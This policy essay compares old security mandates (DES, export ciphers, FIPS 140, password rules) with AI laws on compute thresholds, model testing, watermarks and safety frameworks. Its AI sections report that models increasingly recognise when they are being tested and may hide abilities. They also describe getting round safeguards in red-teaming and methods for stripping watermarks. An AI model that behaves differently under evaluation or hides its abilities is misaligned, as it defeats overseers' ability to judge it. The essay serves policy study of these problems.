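E stands for DES encryption and D for decryption. If L and R are the same, the decryption cancels the first encryption and leaves ordinary DES, which allowed the device to work with older equipment. The device therefore also let users create single 56-bit keys, and its software did not tie the two halves of a longer key together. An attacker could ask for two single keys, find each by exhaustive search, and join them into a 112-bit key. The device accepted this as a strong key and encrypted the bank's other keys with it, so the attacker could export and read them all. The two searches take at most 2⁵⁷ steps, compared with 2¹¹² to try every double key. In 2001 the job took two days. The FIPS evaluation had not covered the flawed software.

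NIST probably kept Dual EC because it deferred to the NSA. Compatibility cannot explain the decision, since two computers can communicate even if they generate random numbers in different ways. NIST could have dropped the generator without cutting anybody off.

Checklist audits had the most influence in the password case, though FIPS 140 and the Orange Book also gave purchasing officers a list to check. Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* criticizes ISO 27001, a widely used certificate for security management, more broadly. It says that almost all large breaches happen at certified firms and that auditors rely on what the firms tell them. The breach pattern is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the firms with the most data to lose are probably also the most likely to buy certification. By contrast, no auditor asked operators to keep export ciphers on their web servers, and South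 Korean banks have had no legal duty to install the programs since 2015.

Certificates also protect companies from liability. Anderson imagines a bank that buys a certified product and is then sued by a customer who has lost money to fraud. The bank argues that it followed the industry's standards and that an expert approved the system. The product's maker therefore has little reason to do more than satisfy the certifier. Murdoch and colleagues report that in real disputes, banks have asked courts to treat certification as evidence that the customer was at fault, often without disclosing the certifier's report. Legislatures sometimes offer similar protection directly. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) discusses an Ohio law that favours businesses with appropriate controls, such as those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Liability probably helps to explain the Korean programs and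 the old password rules, but not export ciphers, which gave web server operators no legal defence.

Vendors had a financial stake in the Korean programs and, through RSA Security's reported contract with the NSA, in Dual EC. Certification can also protect established companies from new competitors. According to Anderson, smartcard makers have pressed laboratories to demand that rivals develop their products on computers cut off from the internet. A start-up now needs several million euros and several years to bring certified key-storage hardware to market. But vendors do not always defend a weak rule. American software companies wanted the export limit lifted, and nobody earns much from requiring symbols in passwords.

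The cost of recertifying matters most under FIPS 140. According to Anderson, the payment card industry's standard is the only one available that can cope with regular updates. Certificates also go out of date outside computing. A laboratory certified some bank vaults to resist burglars for ten minutes, but burglars with a modern angle grinder can open them in much less. Insurers' laboratories in Germany have withdrawn certificates as attacks improved, but American ones seem reluctant to, perhaps because they fear lawsuits. The cost of recertifying does not explain why the password rules lasted, since most organisations can drop one by changing a setting.

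When everyone uses the same technique, they all have to replace it together, and attackers gain more by breaking it. This was true of DES, of the two primes behind most export-grade Diffie–Hellman connections, and of the few programs on most Korean computers. Universal use makes a technique's weaknesses more harmful, but it does not cause them. AES is at least as widely used as DES was, and it is still secure.

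A weak security practice that nobody defends can last as long as one with many defenders, but it ends much faster once somebody demonstrates an attack. Export ciphers survived for 16 years almost entirely because of compatibility and inertia, and most affected operators dropped export RSA soon after they learned of FREAK. The Korean programs also earned money for vendors and probably protected banks from blame. Many banks still require them despite the attacks of 2023.

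### Mandates that worked, and a weakness that nobody required

The table includes only techniques that failed, so it cannot show how often mandates fail. Participants in a 2004 workshop at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, saw the same problem with studies of certification. One panellist said that people thought a C2 rating under the Orange Book "meant something, but it didn't". Others suggested also looking at successes, such as the Federal Aviation Administration's years of certifying aircraft software.

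*Assurance and Sustainability* recounts how the FAA let Boeing's engineers take over much of the safety evaluation of the company's aircraft. On the 737 Max, Boeing let a single sensor trigger software that could push the nose down, and did not describe the software in the pilots' manual. Two crashes killed 346 people. Flying had still become safer over several decades, but the crashes show that a safety regime can look successful in one decade and fail in the next.

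The US government's order on HTTPS is a better test of the idea that mandates keep techniques from changing. HTTPS is the web protocol sent through TLS, which prevents others on the same network from reading or altering a page. *HTTPS Everywhere for Government* (Scott, 2015) announced on 8 June 2015 that all public federal websites had to use HTTPS by the end of 2016. The order also required HSTS, a setting that tells browsers to refuse unencrypted connections to a site.

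When the order came out, about 30% of the executive branch's main .gov domains used HTTPS and 2% used HSTS. By January 2017, the figures were about 75% and 43%, according to 18F's *Tracking the U.S. government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017). Agencies had done less for the 26,000 known subdomains, many of them abandoned or used for testing. GCN (2017), a government technology magazine, reported that 31% of about 1,200 monitored domains had not finished converting after the deadline.

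18F, a team of government programmers, asked whether agencies would have switched without the order. It had helped agencies comply, so it had an interest in a good result. In October 2016, about 33% of the million most popular websites supported HTTPS and 3% used HSTS, roughly where the government had started 16 months earlier. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups of sites differ and the figures for popular sites come from a single date. But a gap of 40 percentage points in HSTS is hard to explain without the order. The government's use of HSTS also rose sharply in December 2016, just before the deadline.

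The order was prescriptive in that it named a protocol, but it did not specify a cipher or key length. Its *Compliance Guide* told agencies to follow "technical best practices around TLS quality", listed on a government website that officials could update. Agencies could therefore adopt TLS 1.3 in 2018 without waiting for a new order. The guide also advised them to consider dropping support for old browsers, whereas earlier advice to keep supporting them had kept export ciphers in use. Anyone could check compliance by visiting an agency's site, and this was a good check because it measured almost exactly what the government wanted, an encrypted connection.

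Most of these features match the findings of a broader 2025 study by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND examined security rules in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and concluded that compliance depends on capable leadership, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. The government's chief information officer signed the HTTPS order, and a public dashboard tracked every agency's compliance. Enforcement was gentler, relying on the dashboard and reports to each agency's head of security.

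In October 2017 the Department of Homeland Security went further with Binding Operational Directive 18-01. Agencies had a year to set up DMARC, a system that lets the owner of an internet domain tell mail servers to reject messages that falsely use its name. They had 120 days to switch off SSLv2, SSLv3, RC4 and Triple DES on their web servers. A mandate can evidently retire a technique as well as preserve one, since this directive required agencies to remove Triple DES from their websites about six years before NIST's general approval of it ended.

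Unencrypted HTTP shows that a weak technique can also last without a mandate. No law required websites to use it, and Netscape had offered an encrypted alternative since 1995. Twenty-one years later, two-thirds of the million most popular sites still did not support HTTPS, a longer lag than any in the table except the 28 years for DES. Many owners did not switch because certificates used to cost money and their pages held nothing secret, but an attacker could still insert malware into those pages. Voluntary certification can fail as well. *Assurance and Sustainability* describes Ben Edelman's study of Trust-e, a voluntary certification scheme for websites. Certified sites were more likely than others to try to install malware on visitors' computers, because respectable brands did not bother with the certificate.

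So a mandate is neither necessary nor sufficient to lock in a technique. The mandates that did the most harm prevented people from using something better. The export limit capped the length of keys, agencies needed a waiver to use a cipher other than DES, and a company that patched certified code lost its certificate. Utilities must still make their staff change passwords. By contrast, the HTTPS order set a minimum that agencies could exceed. C2 was also a minimum, and the Orange Book's main harm was years of wasted work rather than locking buyers into a weak technique. The Korean rule looks like a minimum too, but each program it required brought its own flaws, which a bank could not make up for by adding more protections.

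### Two general explanations

Murdoch and colleagues blame the way certification works. They compare modern schemes with the 1970 task force report that preceded the Orange Book, known as the Ware Report after its chair, Willis Ware. Ware wanted experts working for a system's owner to test the system. Vendors now choose and pay the laboratories, so they have a reason to look for a lenient one. In principle a laboratory can lose its licence for poor work, but the researchers knew of no case where one had. Laboratories with high standards complained that they lost business.

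One of their examples is a card terminal advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A criminal could cut a small hole in its case and hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried customers' PINs unencrypted. A licensed laboratory had tested the terminal, but no government body had reviewed the result, and the researchers could not find out which laboratory it was.

This conflict of interest is only part of the problem. The NSA did the Orange Book evaluations itself and taxpayers paid for them, but the scheme still failed because it was slow and buyers did not want what it certified. FIPS 140 laboratories catch many flaws even though vendors pay them.

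Ware also wanted inspectors to check each system where it was installed, and again as circumstances changed, whereas modern schemes mostly examine a product's design. This criticism fits the cases better. Windows NT received its C2 rating for a machine with no network connection, and the IBM 4758 combined certified hardware with software that nobody had evaluated. Murdoch and colleagues suggest recertifying a product whenever criminals become more capable. That would have helped with the card terminal, but under FIPS 140 the wait for recertification keeps customers on flawed code. Better certification could not have corrected the export limit, the password rules or the length of the DES key. In those cases the specification itself was weak, and even perfect testing would have confirmed only that products met it.

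A second explanation is political. Stewart Baker was the NSA's top lawyer in the early 1990s, when the agency was defending export controls. In his 2025 essay *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, he argues that setting security standards and testing computers against them has been "at best a partial success", but is still the closest thing to an answer that anyone has found. The essay was commissioned by Microsoft, whose AI products would have to pass any tests that governments impose.

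Baker attributes the failures partly to the politics of the period, and several cases support this. The NSA and IBM negotiated the length of the DES key, the 40-bit limit was probably a compromise, and the South Korean government wanted a national cipher. Politics explains less about the password appendix, which Bill Burr wrote without good data, or about FIPS 140, where careful testing causes the delay.

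The commissioned studies covered eight fields, from aviation to genome editing. A companion page, Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, reports that experts in all eight agreed that early choices are hard to undo, because they carry what Baker calls the "DNA" of their moment. The Orange Book was written with shared mainframes in mind, and the Korean regulation followed a single kind of theft. Early choices can still be changed, however. NIST reversed its password advice after 13 years, and it replaced private dealings over DES with open contests.

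In Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, a podcast about the same project, the company's policy director Amanda Craig Deckard compares medicines with software. Drug regulators concentrate on tests before sale, and the later monitoring they require does not always happen. Software companies came to rely on outside researchers to report flaws after release, perhaps because so few products had to pass a test first. Outsiders found the export-cipher attacks, the Korean flaws and the weakness in Dual EC. But a report achieves little unless somebody has to act on it, and nobody had to act on the reports about Dual EC.

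In *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber*, former White House cybersecurity official Camille Stewart Gloster draws a more hopeful lesson from the same field, arguing that cybersecurity improved by turning good practice into adaptable standards, and that a lack of rules can itself lock in flawed systems. The history of unencrypted HTTP supports the second point. The first holds only for rules that a standard's issuer can revise itself. NIST could rewrite its own password guideline, but not the copies of the old rules in other organisations' standards.

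## Safety methods that AI laws already name

Since 2024, lawmakers have written four safety methods into AI legislation: a training-compute threshold above which duties apply, tests of the model, machine-readable marks in its output, and a published plan for managing its risks. The first of these duties began to apply in August 2025, so nobody can yet measure how long the methods will stay in law despite evidence against them. But it is already clear who can change each method, and there is some evidence on how well each works.

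| Law | What it relies on | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 55 | Compute threshold; model evaluation | Applies to new models since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Marking of AI-generated content | Applies to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December |
| California SB 53 | Compute threshold; published framework | In force since January 2026 |
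| California SB 942 | Marking of AI-generated content | Start date moved from January to August 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Compute threshold; published framework | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US House bill (FRONTIER Act) | Compute threshold; published framework; outside verification | In committee |
| China's labelling measures | Visible labels; marks in file data | In force since September 2025 |

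The EU has already amended its AI Act once. The European Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, and the final text appeared on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amendment mostly gave companies more time. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into some regulated products, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Eight months is quick compared with the earlier cases, but few companies would oppose getting more time.

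### Training computation as a threshold

The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. A model belongs to this group if it has "high impact capabilities". Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, regulators presume that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications.

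The American threshold is ten times higher. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", in the words of Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. Two members of the US House also used it in a draft published in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act, the bill that grew out of that draft, keeps the figure.

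Anyone who knows a language model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate its position. Most of the computation usually goes into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The usual approximation is

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training program calculates how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

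| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Computation | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| The same model with more text | 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

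DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small part of them for each token. It roughly matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on many benchmarks with less than a tenth of the computation.

Training after pretraining weakens the measure further. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the training program rewards its successes. DeepSeek used this method to turn V3 into a reasoning model, R1. The company reports that this took about 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for V3 itself. V3 solved 39% of the problems in a well-known American mathematics competition, and R1 solved 80%. About 5% more processor time doubled the score, and the total training computation was still well below the European threshold.

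SB 53 counts the computing operations used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold, as Orrick notes, and the AI Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble) take a similar approach. A developer therefore cannot stay below the threshold by relabelling part of the training. But counting these operations does not help much when a small number of them can change what a model is able to do.

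None of these laws counts the computation a model uses to answer questions, so using more of it doesn't change the model's legal status. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 500-token answer from the 70-billion-parameter model takes 7 × 10¹³ FLOP. If the model first reasons for 50,000 tokens, it uses about a hundred times as much and often does much better on hard problems. R1's gain came partly from long reasoning. A user can also run the model many times and keep the best attempt.

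Better training methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given ability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that this computation halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, if a model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train when California passed SB 53 in September 2025, training one of equal ability two years later would take an eighth as much, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate is uncertain, but a fixed compute threshold has the same problem as the 56-bit DES key, because what the number represents changes at a roughly predictable rate.

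A training-computation threshold can also cover too many models. When the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained the 10²⁵ threshold, a handful of companies were developing models that large, and training one cost tens of millions of euros. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold. As chips get cheaper, more models cross it, including some that are far less capable than the leading ones. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. The threshold may therefore miss a capable model trained with relatively little computation and include a mediocre one trained with more.

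Legislators still have good reasons to use a training-compute threshold. A developer plans a large training run months ahead and has to reserve the chips, so it can know before starting that it will cross the threshold. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points out that the AI Act's recitals rely on this. Tests of a model's abilities come later and leave more room for argument. The threshold also spares most universities and small companies, because they cannot afford such runs. A regulator can check compute from records of chips and running time without agreeing with the developer about what makes a model dangerous.

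### Who can move the line

Under the AI Act, a model trained with more computation than a set threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. The provider can try to show that it does not, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. DeepSeek-V3 could therefore have come under the European duties, but it could not have been a frontier model under SB 53, however capable it was.

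The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, which is EU legislation that the Commission adopts alone. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states have three months to object and can extend this period by another three. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary, so it has a duty to act as well as the power.

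From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the Legislature can change them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the RAISE Act gives New York's financial regulator broad rulemaking authority, but changing a number in a statute normally requires legislation.

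Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would review the compute threshold at least every two years. The official could change the threshold by regulation, with at least 180 days' notice, but only to "increase" it.

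That makes sense if the main worry is that cheaper chips will bring harmless models under the law. But it does not address better algorithms, which can make a model below the threshold dangerous. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", but algorithmic advances will often be a reason to lower the threshold, and Congress would have to amend the Act to do that. The sponsors may have wanted to reassure smaller developers that no official could extend the law to them. They may still change the clause. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

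### Model evaluation and adversarial testing

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to bypass the model's safeguards or make it do something harmful.

The Act does not specify which tests to run. Article 56 leaves the details to codes of practice, which the Commission's AI Office helps to organise. Independent experts drafted the first code with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025, about ten months after the work began. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that summer, while Meta refused. Until a formal European standard exists, signatories can use the code to show that they comply with Article 55. Other companies have to convince the Commission that their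 own methods are adequate.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists several kinds of evaluation, such as question sets, practical tasks, adversarial testing and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Each company defines the levels of risk it will accept and explains how it will recognise them. The code doesn't require a model to reach any particular benchmark score. The AI Office can organise a revision without a vote in the European Parliament, so a method that stops working could be removed fairly quickly.

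What counts as "state of the art" also changes without anybody amending the law. But a provider cannot check its own compliance as easily as a Massachusetts company can check that it used a 128-bit key. If a provider and the Commission disagree about whether a test was good enough, a court may have to decide what the state of the art was on the day of the test.

Adversarial testing finds real problems. The UK AI Security Institute (2025), a government body that tests models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had examined. It also reported that getting round them was becoming harder. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. Like the FIPS 140 laboratories, the testers catch flaws that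 a developer can then repair, but they have not shown that any model is free of flaws.

Failing to find a flaw is weaker evidence than it seems. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *p* is greater than about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, one can therefore be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. A service that answers ten million requests a day could still fail 3,000 times daily.

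The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, hide an ability, or not change its behaviour at all. Evaluators cannot tell which from a good score alone, so good scores have become harder to interpret.

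FIPS 140 test results usually hold outside the laboratory. An encryption module given a known input returns the same output in a bank as in a laboratory, unless somebody has programmed it to cheat. The C2 rating of Windows NT is a closer parallel to AI testing, because it applied only to a machine with no network connection. A C2 rating or an AI test result can be correct and still provide little information about how the product behaves in the conditions in which people use it.

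This creates a problem for the word "standardised" in Article 55. If every developer runs the same tests, a regulator can compare the results. But widely used tests end up in training data, and a model can probably recognise a test more easily if it has seen it before. The code of practice partly addresses this by telling companies to use methods that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators. It does not prescribe a technique, which is sensible because no reliable one exists.

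The American state laws do not prescribe tests. The FRONTIER Act would instead have the government license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to judge whether the largest developers control their risks well enough. An applicant would have to describe its benchmarks and methods and explain how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if "evolution of technology renders the IVO's methods obsolete".

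Few of the older schemes had a rule like that. But the developer would choose and pay the verifier, as vendors do with FIPS 140 laboratories. The bill includes rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly report to Congress on the verifiers' independence. Officials might still be unwilling to put a verifier out of business for using outdated methods.

### Marks in AI-generated content

Rules on marking AI-generated content come closest to naming a technique. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The marking methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible".

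SB 942, a 2024 California law, covers images, video and audio but not text. It applies to providers with more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure of the provider's name, the system and the date in their output, and offer the public a free tool that detects it. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible".

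China's rules are much more specific. In March 2025, its internet regulator and three other agencies issued measures together with a compulsory national standard. Providers must add both a label that people can notice and a record in the file's metadata (the information a file carries about itself). The standard requires the lettering on an image label to be at least 5% of the length of the image's shorter side. An audio file can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm of the letters "AI" in Morse code. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

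Metadata is easy to add, but it disappears when somebody takes a screenshot, and many websites strip it from files that users upload. In autumn 2025, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, posted about 500 AI-generated images and videos on several large platforms. The platforms labelled only about 30% of them, although several of the companies had promised to label such content.

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it survives copying. Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) described a simple one for text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model picks each token, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the software nudges the model towards green. A reader notices nothing, but someone who knows the rule can count the green tokens. If a text has *T* tokens and *G* of them are green, the test statistic is

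z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

Ordinary writing has about as many green tokens as red, so *z* is usually close to zero. In a text of 200 tokens with 150 green ones, *z* is about 7, which would happen by chance less than one time in a trillion. If someone has another program rephrase the text and only 115 green tokens remain, *z* falls to about 2.1, which ordinary writing reaches about one time in fifty. A school that accused students on that basis would soon accuse an innocent one. Short messages have the same problem even when nobody alters them, because ordinary writing also has at least 15 green tokens out of 20 about one time in fifty.

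Watermarks work when nobody tries to remove them, but they are much less reliable against an attacker. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024) reports that Google tested its SynthID watermark on about 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot, and users noticed no loss of quality. In *UnMarker*, Kassis and Hengartner (2025) attacked seven image watermarks without knowing how any of them worked. After the attack, the most resistant watermark could be detected in only 43% of images.

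Stronger watermarks may not solve this. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang et al., 2024) proves that, under assumptions it argues are plausible, an attacker can remove any watermark without badly damaging the content. The attacker needs a way to make small random changes and a way to reject those that lower the quality. After enough changes, the result is nearly independent of the original, so the watermark is unlikely to survive. AI makes both steps easier, so attacks should improve as models do. Someone who runs an openly available model on their own computer can also delete the code that adds the watermark.

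The phrase "as far as this is technically feasible" keeps the European and Californian laws from requiring the impossible, but it also makes them hard to enforce, because a provider whose watermark fails can argue that no better one was feasible. A voluntary EU code on marking, which the Commission first published in draft in December 2025, combines several methods on the grounds that no single one is enough. The Commission can help revise that code without amending Article 50. In California, the technical details follow "widely accepted industry standards", so they can change without a vote in the Legislature, which is still needed to change the duty to embed a disclosure. In China, the agencies can revise the measures and the standard without a legislative vote.

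The best argument for marking is that most people who use AI are not trying to deceive anyone. A mark that survives ordinary sharing can help a newspaper check a picture or help developers keep AI-generated text out of training data. It is much less useful against fraud or propaganda, where the author has a reason to remove it. If people learn to expect a label on AI-generated pictures, they may even trust an unlabelled fake more.

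### Published safety frameworks

The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, mainly requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model's parameters from theft. The law does not specify an acceptable level of risk or any particular safeguard.

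Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents this as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. The developer can change its methods at any time, so no other rule in this field is as quick to update. It must review the framework every year and publish the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days of any significant change.

The same freedom lets a company weaken its own rules. In April 2025, before SB 53 became law, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including a public acknowledgement of the change. Under SB 53, a company that did this would have to publish a justification but would not need anyone's approval.

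An early dispute suggests that enforcement will depend on how clearly a company words its safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without the safeguards its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. The law gives companies some reason to be vague, because vague promises are harder to break. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size, though the publicity may matter more.

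New York took a similar route after its governor objected, in a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, that the RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Large developers will have to publish frameworks and follow them, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's financial regulator can make rules under the Act, so New York could later specify what California leaves open.

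The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days, then review them at least once a year. Companies would also need an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, both measured over three years, would have to convince a licensed verifier that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

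This last test is performance-based and would be very hard to apply. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability that a model will contribute to a disaster, and a verifier would also have to weigh that disaster against benefits such as faster medical research. Regulators have the same difficulty with nuclear accidents, but they have decades of operating records for nuclear plants.

The bill would also replace much of the state legislation. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill as targets of the clause that overrides state law. That clause covers catastrophic risk, so California's rules on marking content would apparently remain in force.

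### Techniques, scope tests and processes

These rules fix different things, and so they will probably age in different ways.

| What the law fixes | Examples | Closest earlier case | What happens when it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technique | China's label formats; to a lesser degree, Article 50(2) and SB 942 | Korean banking software | Companies keep adding marks that deceivers remove |
| A scope test | 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP | The 56-bit DES key | The law covers the wrong models |
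| A process | Article 55 and its code; SB 53 and RAISE frameworks | FIPS 140 and Common Criteria evaluations | Companies produce documents and tests that reveal little |

The Chinese standard is an old-style prescriptive rule, specific enough that an inspector can check the height of a label with a ruler. The European and Californian rules, much like South Korea's 2006 regulation, name only a type of product, in this case a hidden mark. A mark also protects best against people who were not the main threat, which is another similarity to the Korean case. But marking is a minimum, so a provider can add a better technique. A useless watermark also does not open a customer's computer to attack, as the Korean programs did, and is more likely to waste effort and create false confidence.

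As with the DES key length, critics can calculate roughly how quickly a compute threshold will become outdated. But an outdated threshold leaves a gap in the law's coverage without forcing anyone to use a bad technique. A bank that used DES in 1998 had weak encryption because the standard had specified it. By contrast, SB 53 doesn't stop a developer just below 10²⁶ FLOP from making its new model safe, though the developer has no duty under the law to publish anything about that model. The FRONTIER Act would make the gap harder to close when the threshold is too high, because its Under Secretary could not lower it.

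The rules on evaluation and frameworks look least like the export limit or the password rules, because a developer can replace its methods without breaking the law. They also avoid the worst feature of FIPS 140, under which a company could lose a product's certificate by fixing a flaw, since none of these laws provides for certificates. Their weakness is more like that of the Common Criteria, under which vendors wrote security requirements to fit what their products already did. A company that writes its own framework can likewise fit it to its existing practices.

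A rule that prescribes a process can also end up requiring a particular technique in practice. Bill Burr's password appendix left designers a choice, but auditors treated it as a requirement for capitals and symbols. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they incorporate industry best practice, and the EU code gives signatories an easier way to show compliance. A company with a better test than the usual one may still run the usual one, because its lawyers know that regulators will accept it. If models learn to recognise the usual test, the company will have to run both or explain to the Commission why it stopped using the usual one.

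## Ways to write an AI safety duty so that its method can change

Suppose a legislature wants AI developers to red-team every model before release, which means having testers attack it to find failures. Its main worry is that a model will help an untrained person make a biological weapon. A drafter could write this duty in three ways:

- As a fixed protocol: "Ten testers must each spend 40 hours trying to get answers to the 500 forbidden questions in the Schedule. A developer may not release a model that answers more than five."
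- As a stated result: "A developer may not release a model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, including a person who tries to bypass its safeguards."
- As a stated result with a replaceable annex: the same prohibition, followed by "A developer must show compliance by a test in the Annex, or by another method that it proves to be at least as reliable. The regulator may add, suspend or remove tests."

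Suppose also that a developer releases a new model every four months. In the first year, all three drafts work reasonably well. Halfway through the second year, researchers show that the 500 questions have leaked into training data. Models trained on the questions refuse to answer them, but do answer when someone asks for the same thing in different words.

Under the fixed protocol, the test remains compulsory, and passing it is still enough to comply. If the legislature took seven years to react, which was the median lag in the earlier cases, the test would stay in force until year nine.

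If the law states the required result, passing a test stops counting as evidence that a model is safe as soon as the test is discredited. A careful developer switches to a better test within weeks, but a careless one keeps the old test and argues that the help its model gives is not "substantial". The regulator then has to prove that it is, perhaps through an experiment with untrained volunteers, and both sides hire experts. If the case takes two years, the developer will have released six more models before the ruling.

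The annex lets the regulator suspend the test within a month. Until the regulator approves a new test, each developer has to defend its own method.

| Draft | When the weak test stops being enough | Models released on the strength of it, from its discovery to the end of year five |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed protocol | Year nine | About ten |
| Stated result | At once on paper; two years later for a developer that resists | None from a careful developer, about six from a careless one |
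| Annex with an attentive regulator | Within a month | One at most |
| Annex that nobody maintains | Whenever somebody updates it | About ten |

The last row has a precedent in US rules for high-risk chemical plants, which set 18 security standards that state results and leave the methods to the plants. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of security rules, reports that the Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without reviewing its cybersecurity guidance for these plants. Some companies found that the standards no longer applied to anything they did.

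### Principles, rules and technology neutrality

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum from performance-based duties, which it calls principles, to prescriptive ones, which it calls rules. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle. Drafters have to choose a point on the spectrum separately for the statute, the regulations under it and voluntary standards, which usually become more specific in that order. The choice depends mainly on how well people understand the risk and whether anyone knows how to reduce it.

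For red-teaming, they recommend fairly abstract rules at all three levels. The law might require only "adequate methods" of testing, or name red-teaming and say that the results should inform the decision to release. Their main reason is that the best way to draw out what a model can do differs between models, and a model's own developer usually knows it best. Testers do this by giving the model tools, wording requests well or training it further. They would make reporting duties much more specific, because governments already know what information they need and companies have reasons to withhold it.

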